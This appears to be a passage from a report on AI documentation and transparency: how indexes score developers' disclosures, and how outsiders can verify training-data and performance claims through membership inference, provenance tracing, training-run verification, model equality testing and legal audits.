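Liang and co-authors, cited by Blankvoort and colleagues, surveyed documentation on a much larger scale but in less depth. They studied 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Only 44.2% of models had a model card, and the cards followed no common structure. Developers most often filled in the section on training and most often left out those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The study was published in 2024 and describes older models, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

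The more recent 2025 index shows different gaps in what the largest developers disclose. Many of these companies publish a model card or a technical report, but Wan found that these documents generally omit essential facts about the model. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

### What a high score rewards

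One objection is that these scores measure effort as much as openness, since companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest. The index team accepts that effort matters a great deal, but argues that the extra points reflect real disclosure because companies that write reports also publish facts that nobody outside could have found. The team also compared the two groups on six indicators where a well-written report can't help, such as whether the model's weights are public. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5. So companies that wrote reports do seem more open, but by a much smaller margin than the totals suggest.

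Vague answers are a more serious problem, because a brief answer can score as well as a detailed one. IBM got a point for listing its safety measures with the sentence "Safety risks are addressed during the SFT phase of alignment", where SFT means further training on example answers. It also got a point for saying it couldn't name government customers without their consent. The team deliberately accepts some such answers, for instance when a contract forbids disclosure or another company holds the information. It would be unfair to penalise a developer for keeping a contract, but IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean it disclosed 95 facts.

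Weights are also a matter of judgement. The index doesn't use any, so the water used to cool the computers during training counts as much as the mix of subjects in the data. An environmental campaigner and a structural engineer would rank those two differently. Blankvoort and colleagues set explicit weights and publish separate scores for each section, so readers can look up the part they care about. They also compared the totals with their own impressions of the documents and found the totals fair. This is a weak check, because the people who designed the questions also scored the answers. One evaluator scored each summary and the other reviewed the result. They recorded no disagreements, whereas the index's scorers, who worked independently, disagreed 138 times.

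A document can be complete and clear but false. Correctness is one of the six qualities in the European assessment, but the evaluators scored it by reading the summaries, not by inspecting the training data. If a developer falsely says it used no synthetic data, the follow-up questions no longer apply, and the section can score 100%. Bria AI did very well in several sections because it says it trains only on licensed data, which leaves it little else to disclose. That may be true, but a developer that lied would get the same marks. Even visible errors can go unpenalized. IBM's change log earned its point although an entry dated May 2024 comes straight after one from April 2025, which is probably a harmless typo.

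### Criteria for settings

None of the index's 100 indicators covers how much results change with the wording of the prompt, the temperature or the reasoning effort. The European questions don't cover this either, because they concern only training data. Seven of the index's indicators relate to settings: three on publishing code and prompts for tests, and one each on version numbers, change logs, hidden instructions and numerical precision.

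The last of these is the most useful to a deployer. IBM says its own service and Replicate run its Granite models at 16 bits, while Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, uses 4 bits by default. A company that switches between them therefore knows to repeat its tests.

EvalEval, a project on the reporting of AI tests, has a tool that could serve as a model for better criteria. For each published result, it checks whether the record includes eight details that someone would need to repeat the test, and flags the result if any detail that applies is missing. A similar list for sensitivity might look like this:

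| Criterion | Earns the point | Doesn't earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Test settings | The prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and precision behind each score | "We used standard settings" |
| Customers' settings | The score at the product's default settings | Only the score at maximum effort |
| Spread | The lowest, average and highest scores over at least five published wordings | Only the best score |
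| Flips | The share of questions answered correctly under some wordings but not others | "Results may vary" |
| Updates | How many answers the new version fixed and how many it broke | "Improved performance" |
| Gaps | A list of settings that nobody has tested | No mention of them |

The structural assistant's sensitivity statement and change log would together earn four of these six points. The statement would lose one point for saying that the developer used the "usual" temperature and reasoning effort without giving either value. It would lose another for reporting the spread over five wordings without publishing the wordings, because a developer could make its assistant look steady by choosing five that are almost identical.

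## Checking whether disclosures are true

A developer that lies convincingly can do as well on these scorecards as an honest one. To catch the lie, someone has to compare the disclosure with the model, the service or the company's own records. Training data disclosures are the hardest of the three to check this way.

### Data that is listed and data that isn't

The developer of the structural assistant might say it trained the assistant on manufacturers' catalogues, building codes and public web pages. A sceptical buyer could ask whether the developer really used everything on that list, which Shen and colleagues call precision, and whether the list includes everything the developer used, which they call recall.

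To check precision, a tester can take some catalogues from the list and look for signs that the model has learned from them. Recall is much harder to check from outside because the tester doesn't know what to look for. For example, if the developer secretly used a pirated library of engineering handbooks, a tester who doesn't suspect this won't test for them.

Recall usually matters more, since a developer has more to gain from hiding a pirated library than from inventing a source. (There are exceptions. A developer that wants to sell to timber firms might claim 30,000 timber documents it never used.)

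### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A typical test works like this:

1. The tester gives the model the text and measures its loss, which is how badly it predicts each next fragment.
2. The tester adjusts for how predictable the text is anyway, for example by subtracting another model's loss on it.
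3. If the result is below a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in the training data.

The tester doesn't need the weights or the data, but does need the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

Researchers usually report performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the test gives a higher membership score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluates five methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The best result for Wikipedia articles was 0.579, with the largest model. No method scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code, where the best result was about 0.72.

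Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, developers train large models on enormous datasets and use most texts only about once, so any single text leaves little trace. Second, texts outside the training data overlap with those in it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in it. Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but they compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, and a test can do well on that comparison by detecting a text's date.

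A more expensive method does somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights. They trained each one on a random half of a collection of documents, so that they could compare models trained on a given document with models that weren't. Even then, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they made two training passes over half as much data, so repeated texts are easier to detect. Few outsiders, however, could afford to train even one copy of a leading model, let alone the 128 that Hayes and colleagues used for each test.

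A test with an AUC of about 0.65 might flag 60% of the documents a developer used and 30% of those it didn't. If the developer used 100 of 1,000 suspected handbooks, the test would flag 60 of the 100 and 270 of the other 900, so more than four in five flagged handbooks would be ones the developer hadn't used.

A developer can also make detection harder by rewriting the text before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrased documents, then used nine methods to try to detect the originals. The methods performed much worse, although the models had still learned the content. Developers may do this without intending to deceive, since many now train on synthetic text, some of which may be paraphrased from existing documents.

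#### Planting evidence in advance

A court would want to know how often a test wrongly indicates that a model was trained on a text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders can't measure this for a commercial model, because they would have to train the same model again without the disputed text, and they have neither the data nor the money. Testing other texts that the model definitely hasn't seen doesn't solve the problem, because they may differ from the disputed text in other ways.

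An author can get round this by preparing before publication. Suppose she prints a random nine-digit number in her handbook on timber joints. Later she measures how well the model predicts her number and 999 others, also chosen at random. If the model never saw the handbook, her number is no more likely to rank high than any other. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general,

false accusation rate ≤ k / N

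where N is the number of alternatives, including the real one, and k is the lowest rank that she will accept as proof. If she insists on first place out of 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1 in 1,000.

They also accept watermarks, which are hidden patterns that an owner adds to data before releasing it, and extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage. Only extraction could help someone who has already published, like the illustrator with her heron. None of the three can prove that a developer didn't use the data. If a test finds no trace of the number in the model, the developer may have deleted it, or may have trained the model on it once without leaving a trace.

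### Tracing an answer to open data

When a developer publishes its training data, an outsider can search the data itself. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models while the user waits. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longer and more unusual stretches, up to about one for every 20 fragments of the answer.
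3. For each of these, it retrieves up to ten training documents.
4. It merges stretches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and the answer.

The tool searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. It can do this because the team had already sorted every possible starting point in the text alphabetically, by the words that follow it.

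If the structural assistant had such a tool, the engineer could see that a load rating matches a catalogue from 1998 and look up the current one. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or that the answer is right. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables. On longer snippets, it scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

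OLMoTrace can't show that the published data is complete either. If a developer left a pirated library out of it, the tool would find no match for an answer copied from that library.

### Proving what went into a training run

To establish recall, a checker needs evidence from the training run itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give a trusted verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier then makes several checks:

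1. The developer must have calculated the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset itself, using a public formula. Changing a single character produces a completely different order, so the developer can't invent a matching dataset afterwards.
2. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text unusually well. The verifier checks for this effect at each checkpoint, using a small sample of the data.
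3. The verifier looks for sudden jumps in the weights between checkpoints.
4. The verifier repeats the training between suspicious checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

For the second check, the measure for a text d and a checkpoint W is

memorization = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

The new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data, though repeating parts of the training takes more. In experiments with small language models, the checks detected even small amounts of listed data that the developer had secretly left out of training.

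Secret additions were harder to detect. The memorization check can't find them, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. Repeating the training reveals them only if the verifier repeats the right part. In the main experiment, checkpoints divided the run into 18 parts. If a developer adds a little extra data to one part, a verifier who repeats two at random has an 11% chance of choosing it. If the developer adds data to nine parts, the chance of choosing at least one of them is 76%. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't yet detect copyright violations, which may involve only a few books. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which many developers now use in post-training.

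A newer method, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), uses software that logs a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every training update, along with a code calculated from the data used. The software also repeats a random sample of updates to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change. In tests that repeated 1% of updates, it almost always detected additions, removals and substitutions of data that were large enough to poison a model. It slowed training by at most 19% on models of up to two billion weights.

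Small additions could still escape detection. If the software repeats 1% of updates, it has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 dishonest updates (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), but only a 1% chance of catching a single one. One pirated handbook might affect only a few updates. The method also works only if the developer can't tamper with the software, and it can't certify a model that is already trained. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can use the record to check that test questions weren't in the training data. If customers can reach the model only over the internet, Liu and Sharma list nothing that outsiders can certify.

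Other proposals would protect the developer's secrets better. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model to its claimed data using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. The proof doesn't cover every training step. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), secure chips might one day confirm that a developer didn't use a forbidden dataset, but current versions don't support work spread over many chips, which is how leading models are trained.

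### Repeating the developer's tests

Limitations are easier to check because an outsider can test the product. To reproduce a published score, an evaluator needs the same questions, prompts, settings, scoring rules and model version. Reproducing an agent's score also requires the same software and time limits. Wan and colleagues found that companies often published too little detail for evaluators to reproduce their scores, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release.

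Two truthful scores can differ, as they did for OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version, which scored about 10%. With 290 problems, the sampling error on that score is about 3.5 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

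Epoch AI suggested OpenAI might have used better software around the model, more computing time, or a different set of problems. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said the public model was different from the one it had tested. So the figure may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but a customer who expected the product to solve a quarter of the problems would have been disappointed.

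The engineer's firm could run a smaller check on joints it has already calculated by hand. If the developer says the assistant gets 60% of timber joints right, the firm should expect about 13 to 23 right answers out of 30. A result of 15 wouldn't contradict the developer's figure, but eight would be a good reason to ask for the original test. The firm's joints would have to be about as difficult as the developer's, which the firm can judge only if the developer publishes examples.

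#### Testing a model that stays secret

An auditor can also check a score without seeing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure with three stages. The developer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a code that would no longer match the weights if anyone changed them. The auditor then chooses the test texts, too late for the developer to train on them. Finally, the developer runs the model on those texts and produces a zero-knowledge proof of the score.

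The prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main calculations for a model with 13 billion weights, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Proving all of training would be far slower. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a much smaller image model.

The proof doesn't reveal what data the developer used. It also applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which could behave slightly differently from the original. And it can't show that customers get the model that passed.

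### Checking which model is answering

A company that rents out an open model may compress it to save money, or change its settings, without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to detect this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy of the model running at known settings, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The tester compares this difference with the differences that arise when both sets come from the reference copy.

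The three brackets from earlier show why this takes many answers. The assistant names bracket A 57% of the time at temperature 1 and 72% of the time at 0.5. With ten answers at each temperature, a 15-point gap could easily be luck. With 200, the gap is more than three times its standard error, so the tester can be fairly sure that something differs. The test doesn't show whether the cause is the temperature, the weights or the hidden instructions.

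With an average of ten answers per prompt, the best test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. The researchers then tried it in summer 2024 on 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one company's service for one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven of the 31, or 35%, gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Some of the companies may have made a mistake or disclosed that they were using a compressed version, so the differences don't prove dishonesty. Still, results from testing Meta's original weights might not have applied to those endpoints.

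In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues report that tests based only on text often fail to detect subtle changes to a model, or services that substitute another model for only some requests. Comparing the model's probabilities works better, but many services don't reveal them.

A closed model has no public reference copy, but the engineer's firm could save a few hundred answers to fixed questions and repeat the questions every month. A clear difference in the answers would indicate a change that the company might not have announced, but it wouldn't show whether the new answers are better or worse.

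Secure hardware could provide more direct evidence by certifying which model and software produced each output. The chips exist, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service, and that Google doesn't offer one through the interface that developers use for Gemini.

### Consent, pay and licences

Testing a model can't settle questions of consent, pay or licence terms. That evidence comes from contracts, payroll records, emails and the people who were there. The same records are also the best way to check recall. An invoice for a million scanned books, or a log of what a crawler downloaded, can reveal data that outsiders wouldn't have thought to test for.

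A confidential audit can use these records without publishing them. The auditor signs a secrecy agreement, compares the public summary with the invoices and logs, and reports only whether they agree. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar check of the data itself, run on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. One weakness is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Another is that the auditor can miss a dataset if the company hands over only some of its records.

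Regulators can demand documents, as the AI Office has begun to do, and European law lets the Commission fine a company for a misleading answer. But officials have to understand what they receive. Shen and colleagues point out that American agencies have few AI experts, and that even with a large scientific staff, the FDA couldn't keep up with food labels. The penalties may also be small. Violations of California's Unfair Competition Law cost up to $2,500 each, which would matter little to a large developer unless a court counted a great many violations.

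Whistleblowers can reveal omissions that outside testers can't detect, because an employee may know what the company left off its list. California generally protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the authorities, and that protection should cover reports of AB 2013 violations. A contractor who labels data in another country may have no such protection.

Court discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other, has produced some of the strongest evidence so far. In a case that book authors brought against Anthropic, the judge ruled in 2025 that training on books had not infringed copyright. Ertan and colleagues note that the ruling relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

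Discovery is slow and expensive, however, and it happens only if someone already has grounds to sue. Shen and colleagues explain that under AB 2013, a private plaintiff would have to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure, not just because the developer used her work. Even if she won, she could get only a court order or her money back. The illustrator would probably do better to sue for copyright infringement and ask for the training records in that case.

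### What the law requires auditors to check

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the law mainly concerns how developers manage severe risks, so an auditor might examine a company's safety tests without checking its list of training data. The audits also seem unlikely to cover everyday error rates or sensitivity to prompts. The developer of the structural assistant is probably too small to need an audit.

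The EU's rule on training data summaries covers the right subject but doesn't require an independent audit.

New York City has a narrower rule that comes closer to checking a limitation. Employers there can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't check whether the software picks good employees, where its training data came from, or whether a different setting would change the result. But it does provide separate figures for each group, calculated by someone other than the developer. A similar rule for structural software could require an independent engineer to publish the software's error rate for timber every year.
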